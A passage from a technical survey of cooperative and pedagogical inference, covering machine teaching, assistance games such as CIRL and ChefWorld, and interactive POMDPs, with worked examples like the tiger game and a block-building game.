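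So perfect communication depends on some examples being impossible under some concepts. Suppose the walker in the grass example strays onto forbidden grass once in a hundred walks. The matrix then has no zeros. Wang and colleagues show that scaling preserves the ratio between the products of its two diagonals, here 99 to 1. A learner who sees her on the pavement can therefore never be more than about 91% sure that grass is off limits, however long the recursion runs. Without the slips, the learner would approach certainty. Wang and colleagues also prove that cooperative inference is stable under small changes to the matrix, but here a slip rate of 1% leaves about 9% doubt.

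Most lessons contain more than one example. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020) rescale the matrix after each example to match the learner's new beliefs. In their simulations, a learner taught this way reached the right concept considerably faster than an ordinary Bayesian learner given random examples. However, the teacher has to know the learner's starting beliefs to track how they change from one example to the next.

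### Machine teaching without a learner who knows

Engineers often stop the recursion earlier. In machine teaching, a program chooses the best training examples for a learning algorithm that doesn't consider why they were chosen. This combines a pedagogic informant with a literal agent.

Yang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a learner that has to find a threshold of 1, 2 or 3. Numbers below the threshold are negative and the rest are positive. The teacher shows two labelled numbers. Suppose that she has only these three pairs to choose from, and that the learner divides its belief equally among the thresholds that fit:

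| Pair shown | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 negative, 1 positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 negative, 2 positive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 negative, 3 positive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The best pair for threshold 1 identifies it with certainty, but the best pair for threshold 2 leaves the learner's belief in the correct threshold at 1/2, and the only pair for threshold 3 leaves it at 1/3. The average is 0.611. The teacher is already choosing the best pairs, so any further gain has to come from the learner. When the learner sees that 0 is negative and 3 is positive, it can reason that the teacher had better pairs for the lower thresholds. If it expects the teacher to follow the proportional rule, one round of this reasoning raises its belief in threshold 3 from 1/3 to 0.63. Because the matrix is triangular, the full recursion brings the average to 1.

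If the teacher can also show that 2 is negative and 3 is positive, that pair identifies threshold 3 unambiguously. With a full set of pairs, machine teaching alone scores 1, so the learner gains nothing by reasoning about the teacher. Such reasoning helps when she has no unambiguous example to give, or has one but doesn't give it.

### Machine learners that expect a teacher

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, proposed studying how people teach in a given domain and using a model of that teaching as the program's likelihood. They asked people online to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", and kept 39 people's answers. The examples were far from random. People often followed a string that fitted the rule with a nearly identical one that didn't, such as "[cat]" and then "cat" for a rule requiring brackets. They also mislabelled 6.6% of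 their examples.

Ouyang and Frank then compared a literal learner with one that assumed a teacher like the one in Shafto and Goodman's equations, with an added preference for short lessons. The assumed teacher chose from the sets of examples that people had written. The pedagogical learner was never noticeably worse, and with some settings its average belief in the right rule was 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the literal learner. But each test had only three candidate rules, and the pedagogical learner gained nothing when α was 1. Ouyang and Frank suspect that human teachers may be more selective than α = 1 implies. They also warn that mislabelled examples could especially harm a learner that expects help.

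If a teacher network and a student network train together, they can settle on any code that works, such as a picture of a giraffe for "dog", and people may not be able to follow it. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, avoid this by first training the student on random examples of each concept, then training the teacher to suit that fixed student. Their teacher network learned to show points near opposite corners of a rectangle, as people do. Further rounds of letting the networks adapt to each other did not make the examples easier to interpret. Starting from random examples plays the same role as the literal informant in the earlier models, but the student remains a literal agent and never learns to expect a teacher.

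In 2021, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built that expectation into learners that adjust numerical parameters step by step, as neural networks do. At each step the teacher looks at a random batch of examples and picks the one that should bring the learner's parameters closest to the right values. An ordinary learner moves its parameters against the gradient g, which is the direction in which its error on that example grows fastest. The teacher-aware learner makes an additional adjustment:

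new parameters = old parameters − η·g − 2βη²·(g − ḡ)

Here η is the step size, β is how selective the learner thinks the teacher is, and ḡ is the average gradient over the whole batch, with more weight on the examples the teacher seemed more likely to choose. The last term moves the learner further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from those the teacher passed over. When β = 0, this term disappears, leaving the ordinary learner. Yuan and colleagues number the ordinary learner 0, the teacher 1 and the teacher-aware learner 2, but in the terms used here the teacher-aware learner has depth 1.

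They prove that, under mild assumptions, this learner improves faster than the ordinary one, and they report an advantage with both human and artificial teachers. But the learner has to see the whole batch to calculate ḡ. That is realistic when the teacher picks from a fixed menu on a screen. When she makes up her own examples, the learner has to guess what else she considered, just as a listener has to guess which other words a speaker might have used.

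## Assistance games: when the informant's actions both teach and do the work

Assistance games can model situations in which a person's actions both inform an AI agent and help complete the task, whereas a speaker's words and a teacher's examples serve only to inform. When someone cooks with a robot, the robot can learn something about the meal she wants from each ingredient she prepares, but the ingredient also goes into the meal. Sometimes the action that helps most with the cooking is not the one that reveals most about what she wants.

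### A reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines the game for two players, a human (the informant) and a robot (the agent). A parameter θ describes what the human wants. Both players know the prior probability of each value of θ, but only the human knows the actual value. At each step both choose an action, the state of the world changes, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and θ. They try to maximize the total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

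This reward has no term for teaching, but the human has a reason to be informative because a robot that knows θ will get more reward for both of them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour, instead assumes a literal informant, who acts as an expert would if she were alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the difference with a game about office supplies. The human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples and earn 1.02. A literal robot learns from this only that θ is below ½, so it estimates θ at ¼ and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes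 one of each, she earns 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

By the same sum, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only if θ were exactly ½. Expert demonstrations are therefore not always the best way to teach a robot that expects them. The robot doesn't need to be pragmatic to benefit in this game, because a robot that expected her to teach would also make 50 of each after seeing one of each.

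Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert goes straight to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. Teaching demonstrations also visited other rewarding areas, and a literal robot earned more after watching them. They worked best when the robot assumed a moderately noisy human, because a robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and if it assumes perfect behaviour, many reward functions predict the same path and the human can't show which is right.

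### Doing a task and showing it

People do change their behaviour in roughly this way. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, adapt the pedagogical sampling model so that the teacher's examples are whole paths through a task:

P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observing(R | path)^α

P_observing is the belief a literal observer would have in the reward function R after seeing the path. This observer assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, making a softmax choice at each step.

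In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half for showing a partner where it was. Some goals had two equally short routes, one of which also headed towards another goal at first. Those showing a partner the goal took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times per goal, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. The people showing a partner also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model does not predict. The researchers suggest that they may have done this to signal more clearly that they intended to move directly towards it.

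The second experiment used coloured tiles, some safe and some carrying a penalty. The people who were showing knew which colours were safe and that someone else would have to use this knowledge on a different grid. They visited more of the safe colours than people only doing the task, and often went back and forth between them. On average they revisited 1.38 squares, compared with 0.10 for the people only doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator is just doing the task, recovered the reward functions better from the showing paths than from the doing paths.

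The two groups earned the same number of points, because there was no penalty for stepping on extra safe tiles. The experiment is good evidence that people will teach when they lose no points by doing so, but it didn't measure how much reward they would give up to teach. In a follow-up, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues showed recorded paths to new observers, telling some that the demonstrator had meant to communicate and others that she had not. Observers learned more when the demonstrator had meant to communicate, and also when they believed that she had.

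### A solution with a noisy human

Ho and colleagues' demonstrator cares only about what the observer will believe. In Fisac and colleagues' proposed solution to assistance games, the human cares about the team's reward and teaches only as far as that helps to earn it. In each turn, the robot moves first and the human sees its move before choosing her own.

She makes a softmax choice:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

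Here b is the robot's current belief about θ, and Q is the total reward the team can expect if the goal is θ and they take these two actions. Because Q depends on b, she values an action partly for what the robot will believe after it. Fisac and colleagues assume she can estimate b from the robot's behaviour.

The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with her softmax rule as the informant model:

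b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

When its turn comes, the robot picks the action with the highest expected Q, averaging over the possible values of θ and the human's likely replies. Finally, a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of acting now in terms of the value of the next step, defines Q:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)]

The expectation E averages over the next state s′ and her next action a_H′, and a_R′ is the robot's best action given s′ and its new belief b′.

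These equations are close to those of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the usual model of planning when some of the state is hidden. In a POMDP, the designer specifies how likely each observation is in each state, so the belief update is settled before planning begins. Here the robot observes the human's action, whose likelihood depends on Q, and Q depends on b′, the belief that the update produces. The robot therefore has to find Q and the update together, as a fixed point. Fisac and colleagues do this by working backwards from the last turn, solving for one fixed point at each step. Large games remain hard to solve even with this method.

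They tested the solution on ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. She would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, and they make it. A literal robot that sees the same actions gets the recipe wrong.

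With four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start, the simulated pairs cooked the right one this often:

| Human's rationality | Expert human, literal robot (IRL) | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so at β = 1 the human is only about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action that guarantees success as one that guarantees failure. She therefore often spoils the meal herself, however well the robot understands her. At β = 5 the ratio is almost 150, and the robot's understanding makes much more difference.

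In these simulations, the human follows exactly the rule that the robot assumes. Both the human and the robot also differ between the two columns, so some of the gain may come from her teaching and not from the robot's expectation of it. Ho and colleagues' result with the standard IRL algorithm suggests that a literal robot could have achieved part of the gain.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) provides a little evidence from people. Twelve participants cooked with two virtual robots in a similar game. One robot was designed on the assumption that the person would teach it and the other was not, and the participants knew which was which. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the one designed for teaching did much better with five. Over all the tasks, its advantage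 was marginally significant (p = 0.08). Many participants said they behaved the same way with both robots, and one said she always tried to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. Malik and colleagues call this pilot very preliminary, and ten of the twelve participants had a technical background.

### Why the fixed point may not be unique

Fisac and colleagues point out that their equations can have several solutions, as in their example of red and blue buttons. Suppose the human wants a red or a blue object with equal probability, presses one button, and gets a reward of 1 if the robot picks up the right object. If the robot matches colours, the matching button is worth 1 to her and the other 0. With β at 5, she presses the matching button 99.3% of the time, which justifies the robot's reading. If the robot swaps the colours, she presses the opposite button just as often, which justifies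 the swap. But if she uses one code while the robot assumes the other, they succeed only 0.7% of the time.

There is also a fixed point in which the button presses carry no information. The robot ignores them, so she has no reason to prefer either button and presses at random, which gives the robot no reason to start paying attention.

Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the most obvious code, as they do in other coordination problems, but leave open how a robot should find it. The buttons are an extreme case because pressing one only sends a signal. When an action also does some of the work, the task can favour one code over another.

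### The literal robot's ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a block-building game of this kind. The human goes first in each turn, and the two players have already stacked one block on another. The human has one of two shapes in mind. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each player now adds one block, and the team gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one:

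| Human's block, robot's block | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

A perfectly rational literal human who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is equally good, so she chooses each half the time. Let b be the robot's prior belief in the wide shape. After seeing a block at the side, a literal robot's belief in the wide shape is

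b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

This is the ceiling from the grass example, with the side block in place of the pavement. A less rational human would only provide weaker evidence. More generally, if she has k best actions under the true goal, all of which are also among the m best actions under the rival goal, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). When both goals have the same best actions, k equals m and the robot learns nothing.

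The robot builds the wide shape only if its belief in that shape is above ½, and 2b/(1 + b) reaches ½ when b is 1/3. Suppose b is below 1/3 and she wants the wide shape. If she places her block at the side, the robot still believes the tall shape is more likely and adds a block on top. If she places her block on top, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and adds a block at the side. They end up with the tall shape in both cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, even though its only initial fault was a mistaken guess.

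### How one round of best responses removes it

Now suppose the human expects a literal robot and considers how it will reply. In this calculation the literal robot makes a softmax choice too, so it sometimes picks the worse block. Take b as 0.1 and the robot's own rationality parameter as 1. A side block raises the robot's belief in the wide shape to 0.18, and it replies with another side block 22% of the time. After a block on top, it replies with a second one on top 12% of the time. The human can therefore expect these rewards:

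| Her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The two positions were equally good for a literal human who wants the tall shape, but the top is slightly better for a pedagogic one, because a side block would give the robot some reason to suspect the wide shape. If she is perfectly rational, she always places her block on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one. A pragmatic robot that assumes she does this becomes certain of the wide shape when it sees a side block, even if it initially gave that shape a probability of only 0.1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the same holds for any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

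The opposite code, in which a top block signals the wide shape, would waste a block, so the literal human at the bottom of the recursion rules it out, as she did in the grass example.

However, the argument depends on small differences. If the imagined literal robot never made mistakes, it would answer a side block with a top one and a top block with a side one. Both positions would then be worth 0 to a human who wants the wide shape and 2 to one who wants the tall shape, so neither would have a reason to prefer one position. The robot's occasional errors break the tie. The more reliable the human believes the robot to be, the smaller the difference becomes and the more precisely she must respond to it. With the numbers above, a side block lifts the pragmatic robot's belief past ½ only if her own β is above about 10. If the literal robot's parameter is 5 instead of 1, she needs a β of about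 650, so people who are at all careless will not send the signal reliably.

### The theorem and its conditions

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round solves the whole game if the game is action-separable. Action-separability requires two things at the current state and belief, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. First, no action can be among the pedagogic human's best for more than one goal. Second, after any of these best actions, the team must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal all along.

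In the proof, the human's action identifies her goal, whatever it is, so the pragmatic robot becomes certain of it. Because signaling does not reduce the reward, the team then earns the most that a fully informed pair could earn. No pair of strategies can do better. Since the players share one reward, neither can gain by switching strategies, so the pair is also an equilibrium.

Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, tests for both conditions. It calculates the literal robot's belief and reply after each human action, then finds the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal. If an action appears under two goals, or if a signal would reduce the reward, the algorithm classifies the game as not action-separable. Otherwise it returns a list of the actions that signal each goal, and the robot acts on that list. The number of steps grows in proportion to the product of the numbers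 of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The paper's experiments are calculations for the block game, with no human participants. They plot the two robots' beliefs for different priors and levels of rationality. As the human becomes more rational, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty. The results confirm the formulas but do not show whether anyone would place blocks as the pedagogic human does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even when the model of the human is inaccurate, but the theorem does not cover that case.

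Action-separability is a demanding condition because every goal needs at least one action of its own, so the human must have at least as many actions as there are possible goals. Even the block game fails it at the first move, because every first block looks the same and so reveals nothing about the shape. The office supplies game fails it both because it has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ and because teaching means giving up a little reward. One round of reasoning is still enough in that game, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the games in which one action has to stand for several goals.

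Without a condition of this kind, the problem is much harder. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study games with many rounds. In each round the human acts once and the assistant replies, and the goals may change between rounds. They give efficient learning methods that earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

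Realistic tasks can have far more goals than actions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible houses and about 20,000 possible actions. The assistant learns the best response to a model of the human, rather than a code that identifies the house in one move. The model draws on imitation learning and depends only on the house the human wants and what the players have built so far. Since this modeled human takes no account of the assistant's beliefs, the assistant has depth 0. It still significantly reduced the number of actions that real players needed, and it could learn from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

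## Interactive POMDPs: tracking what the informant believes about the agent over time

Fisac and colleagues' solution to assistance games assumes that the human can estimate the robot's belief from its behaviour. In a real kitchen, she will sometimes misjudge that belief. If she thinks the robot already knows that she wants soup, she has no reason to give it another hint, and a robot that expects her to correct its mistakes may take her silence as agreement. To avoid this, the robot has to keep updating its estimate of what she thinks it believes. Interactive POMDPs are planning models that let it do this.

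### The tiger game

A POMDP consists of a set of hidden states S, a set of actions A, a set of possible observations, and three functions. The transition function T gives the probability that an action turns one state into another, the observation function O gives the probability of each observation, and R gives the reward. The agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After it takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

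b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and O weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state. The belief contains all the information from the past that the agent needs for planning, so it doesn't have to store the whole history.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) illustrates this with the tiger game, a standard example. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize lies behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The player can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door that is safe with probability p has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), which is better than listening only if p is above 0.9.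 A single growl raises the player's belief that the opposite door is safe from 0.5 to 0.85, which gives opening it an expected reward of −6.5. A second growl from the same side raises the belief to 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7.

Suppose a second player can also listen and open doors, and that the tiger moves to a random side whenever anyone opens a door. An ordinary POMDP can only treat her actions as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi model her as opening each door 10% of the time and listening 80% of the time. With one move left, a player opens a door only if the probability she assigns to the tiger being on the left is below 0.1 or above 0.9. If that probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, her actions have these same average frequencies. An agent that plans with this noise relies less on old growls, because the tiger may have moved since. But it uses the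 same percentages throughout the game, even when she has probably heard enough to open a door.

### Putting the other player into the state

An interactive POMDP replaces each state s with an interactive state (s, m), where m is a model of the other player, and the agent's belief is a probability distribution over these pairs. A subintentional model predicts the other player's actions without attributing reasons to her. In such a model she might, for instance, act at random or choose each action with a fixed but unknown frequency. In an intentional model, she has beliefs and preferences and acts rationally on them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi separate her belief, which changes during the game, from her frame, which contains everything else about her, including her reward function and the accuracy of her senses.

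An informant's frame includes what she wants, so the agent can be unsure about both her goal and her beliefs. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, argue for modeling interactive learning from a human teacher this way. What the agent is supposed to learn becomes a hidden part of the state, and the agent treats all the teacher's signals as evidence about it. They expect the approach to handle the most common kinds of teaching signal and to give the agent a principled way to choose actions and update its beliefs.

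Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither player can directly observe or change the other's model. An informant can therefore influence the agent's belief only by changing what it observes. She can do this by covering its sensors, if the designer includes the state of the sensors in s. These assumptions exclude an engineer who reads the agent's probabilities from its memory or edits its reward function. They also keep the informant's own frame fixed, so what she wants cannot change. A designer can partly get around this by making her reward depend on a hidden fact about the world, so that she discovers what she wants during the game.

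### One update, step by step

With a_H and a_R for the informant's and the agent's actions, a for the pair, and o_H and o_R for what each of them observes, the belief update is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ_(s, m) b(s, m) · Σ_a_H P(a_H | m) · T(s, a, s′) · O_R(s′, a, o_R) · Σ_o_H O_H(s′, a, o_H) · F(m, a_H, o_H, m′)

F is 1 if model m turns into model m′ after she does a_H and observes o_H, and 0 otherwise. For each pair (s, m), the agent does five things:

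1. It predicts her action, P(a_H | m). If the model is intentional, this means solving her planning problem from her point of view.
2. It predicts how the two actions change the physical state, using T.
3. It predicts what she will observe in the new state, using O_H.
4. It updates her belief inside its own, using F.
5. It weighs the result by how well it explains the agent's own observation, using O_R.

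In the two-player tiger game, each player hears growls and may also hear the other's door creak. About 90% of the time, the creak or its absence correctly indicates what the other player did. Suppose the agent has no idea where the tiger is and knows that the other player doesn't either. It listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

The agent first solves her problem for a belief of 0.5 and finds that she will listen, so the tiger stays where it is. She will hear a growl from the correct side 85% of the time, which will move her belief in "left" to either 0.85 or 0.15. This gives four interactive states, which the agent then weighs by the growl it heard itself:

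| Where the tiger is | Her belief in "left" | Predicted probability | Probability after the agent's growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Hearing no creak doesn't change the agent's beliefs, because it was already sure that she would listen. It now assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, the same as if it had played alone. It also assigns probability 0.745 to her thinking that the tiger is probably on the left. It never observed what she heard, but it can infer this because both growls came from the same tiger.

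Knowing her belief helps the agent predict when she will open a door, which makes all the earlier growls worthless. In another calculation, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi start the agent with no information about her belief. After hearing one growl and no creak in a three-move game, it puts the probability that she will listen next at 97%, while the noise model would still assume 80%. With one move left, the two methods do equally well. With two, the interactive agent does better because it knows she will play differently on her last move. With three, it also gains from tracking her beliefs. These results were calculated for one small game with no human players, and they assume the agent already knows her frame.

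### Why the nesting has to stop

At level 0, a player has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other player as noise. A level-1 player has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other player, a level-2 player has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. The agent solves the models from the lowest level up, since each level supplies the action probabilities that the next one needs. *NestRL* (2026) applies this structure to teams of people and AI systems, and paraphrases level 2 as "I reason about how you reason about me". *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) instead starts counting at −1, and its level 0 is an agent that performs ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This is a literal agent, which has strategy level 1 in the numbering used here.

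Without a bottom level, the recursion never ends. If two programs each choose a move by first running the other, neither ever moves, because each run starts another. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the difficulty to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop, which no program can solve for every case. Agents with infinitely nested beliefs correspond to functions that no program can compute. A program can get closer to the ideal answer by computing more levels, but in general it cannot reach that answer in a finite time.

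Even finitely nested beliefs are hard to compute. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, explain that a designer cannot convert the problem into an ordinary POMDP and use an existing solver, because predicting how the informant's belief will change requires solving her planning problem too. They approximate the beliefs at each level with random samples.

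An agent with strategy level l can consider several models of the informant at once, but only at levels up to l − 1, and learn from her behaviour which fits best. If she reasons at level l or above, all of these models are wrong, and more evidence will only help the agent choose among them. The man in Strawson's example of the leaking roof is in this position, because the woman reasons one layer further than he does.

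### When the informant sends messages

*How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) adds messages to the framework to create communicative interactive POMDPs. A message gives probabilities for part of the interactive state, such as "the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6". It is an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver, and it affects the physical world only through what the receiver does after hearing it. Silence is also a message and can be informative.

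People can also send messages about beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz's example is a puzzle in which Cheryl lists ten possible dates for her birthday: May 15, 16 and 19, June 17 and 18, July 14 and 16, and August 14, 15 and 17. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the date, but knows that Bernard doesn't either. Only the 18th and 19th appear once in the list, so Albert can be sure of this only if the month isn't May or June. Bernard then says that he now knows the date, which rules out the 14th. When Albert says that he knows too, the date must be July 16, because August would still leave him two dates. Neither of them mentions a month or day, so a listener can solve the puzzle only by modelling what each of them knows.

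The puzzle assumes that everyone is honest and well informed, but an agent often can't be sure of either. Suppose you expect a morning in Palo Alto to be about 60°F, and your friend Joe checks the weather and tells you that it is 45. He may be playing a prank, or his weather app may be set to Chicago. In a simple case where only the speaker observes the world, the update after hearing message u keeps these two doubts apart:

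b′(s, m′) ∝ P(u | m′) · Σ_(m, o_H) P(m′ | m, o_H) · P(o_H | s, m) · b(s, m)

P(u | m′) represents the speaker's sincerity, meaning how likely he is to say u given what he now believes. The sum represents how well informed he is, combining what he would observe if the state were s with how his beliefs would change after observing it. If Joe then puts on shorts, that is evidence that he doesn't believe it is 45 degrees, which makes a prank more likely.

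The agent calculates sincerity by assuming that the speaker chooses among her possible messages and actions by softmax. Unlike S1 in the rational speech act models, this speaker will lie if she expects to gain by it. She also looks ahead, so she may tell the truth so that the agent will believe her later. Joe might give up his joke for this reason if he knows his friend will be around long enough to get back at him.

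### Comparing growls without counting them twice

Gmytrasiewicz's version of the tiger game has two players with the same reward. Growls come from the correct side only 60% of the time, and the players lose 100 each if they open different doors. They listen in every round and, from the second round on, each also reports the belief it held after the previous round. The agent has strategy level 2 and knows that the other player is honest. If both of them keep hearing growls from the left, its belief develops like this:

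| Growls the agent has heard | Her latest message | Growls behind the agent's belief | Agent's belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.94 |

When she reports 0.60, the agent works out that she must have heard one growl from the left and adds that growl to its own two. Her next message, 0.77, depends on three growls, but only one is new to the agent. One of the others is the agent's own first growl, which it had told her about, and the agent has already counted the other. An agent that treated 0.77 as independent evidence would reach 0.94 instead of 0.88. The interactive update avoids this double counting because it tracks why she believes what she does.

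Without messages, the agent would need to hear seven growls itself to reach 0.94. The messages also help it predict what she will do. At 0.94, opening the right-hand door is worth about 16 if she opens it too, about 3 if she listens, and −100 if she opens the left one.

Gmytrasiewicz also considers an agent that suspects the informant of having a different reward. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that she wants it to open the wrong door and will report the opposite of what she heard. After two growls from the left, its own evidence puts its belief in "left" at 0.69. Hearing her say "0.60" raises this to 0.74, compared with 0.77 if the agent fully trusted her. Because her message agrees with the growls the agent heard, its suspicion falls slightly, to 18%. If she had reported the right-hand door instead, its suspicion would have risen to 23%. The agent can make this calculation only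 if it has already thought of a motive for lying.

### What level 0 does with a message

An ordinary POMDP contains no sender, so it doesn't specify how likely the agent is to receive a particular message. If a level-0 listener therefore ignores messages, a level-1 speaker who expects such a listener has no reason to send any, and a level-2 listener has no reason to infer anything from what she says. The game with the red and blue buttons has a similar uninformative fixed point.

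Gmytrasiewicz therefore suggests that the level-0 listener take a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − w) · old belief + w · message

In his example, w is 1, so the listener adopts whatever belief the message states. A listener at 0.69 who hears "0.60" would drop to 0.60, whereas the level-2 agent in the same position rises to 0.77. He suggests that a listener could learn w from how well it has done by relying on messages, and he acknowledges that the rule is not Bayesian.

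It also changes the level count, because this literal listener has no informant model and is therefore at level 0, while the literal agent of the earlier sections has strategy level 1. A listener that expects a speaker to plan for it then needs only level 2, one less than the pragmatic agent in the earlier table.

*Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) replaces the average with something closer to Bayes' rule. The listener counts how often it has received each message in each state and uses these frequencies as the likelihood. It still doesn't model why anyone would send the message. The paper's smallest example has two states and two messages, and the listener initially thinks it equally likely that messages match the state always, half the time or never. The listener makes an observation that is 85% reliable and receives a message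 that agrees with it. Its belief in that state becomes 0.85, as it would without the message, but its belief that messages always match rises from 1/3 to 0.57. If the state then changed at random, a new message alone would move the listener's belief in the matching state from 0.5 to 0.73.

In their simulations of the tiger game, the listener became certain faster than an agent that received no messages, at every level of sensor accuracy and noise they tried. But they sent it the same message at every step, and they measured how certain it became, not how often it was right. In a separate test, its estimates of the message frequencies came close to the true values within 30 steps.

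Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz warn that a higher-level sender might exploit this listener with a bait and switch, building trust with true messages before lying. With two possible messages, their counting rule gives a true message a likelihood of 0.9 after the listener has recorded eight true and no false messages in each state. A single lie would then move an undecided listener to a 90% belief in the wrong state. A listener that modelled the sender's motives could notice that the sender now had something to gain from lying, however honest she had been before.

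Other researchers have used the framework for people and robots. *GOMA* (2024) treats communication between a human and a robot as an interactive POMDP whose recursion ends in an ordinary POMDP at level 0. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) extends the recursion to level 1 and gives each party separate rules for what to do and what to say.

### Best responses instead of fixed points

An agent that uses an interactive POMDP starts with beliefs about how the informant behaves, chooses the best response given those beliefs, and revises them as it learns more. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prefer this to looking for an equilibrium, because a game may have several equilibria and an equilibrium doesn't specify what the agent should do if the other player departs from it.

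Both problems appear in the game with the red and blue buttons. Suppose the agent assigns 60% probability to the human pressing the button that matches the object she wants, and 40% to her using the opposite code. She presses red, and the agent gives her the red object, then learns that she wanted the blue one. If people press the button their code requires 99.3% of the time, the agent's belief in the matching code falls to about 1%, and it uses the opposite code from then on. An agent committed to the matching equilibrium would treat the same event as a rare slip and keep assuming the matching code.

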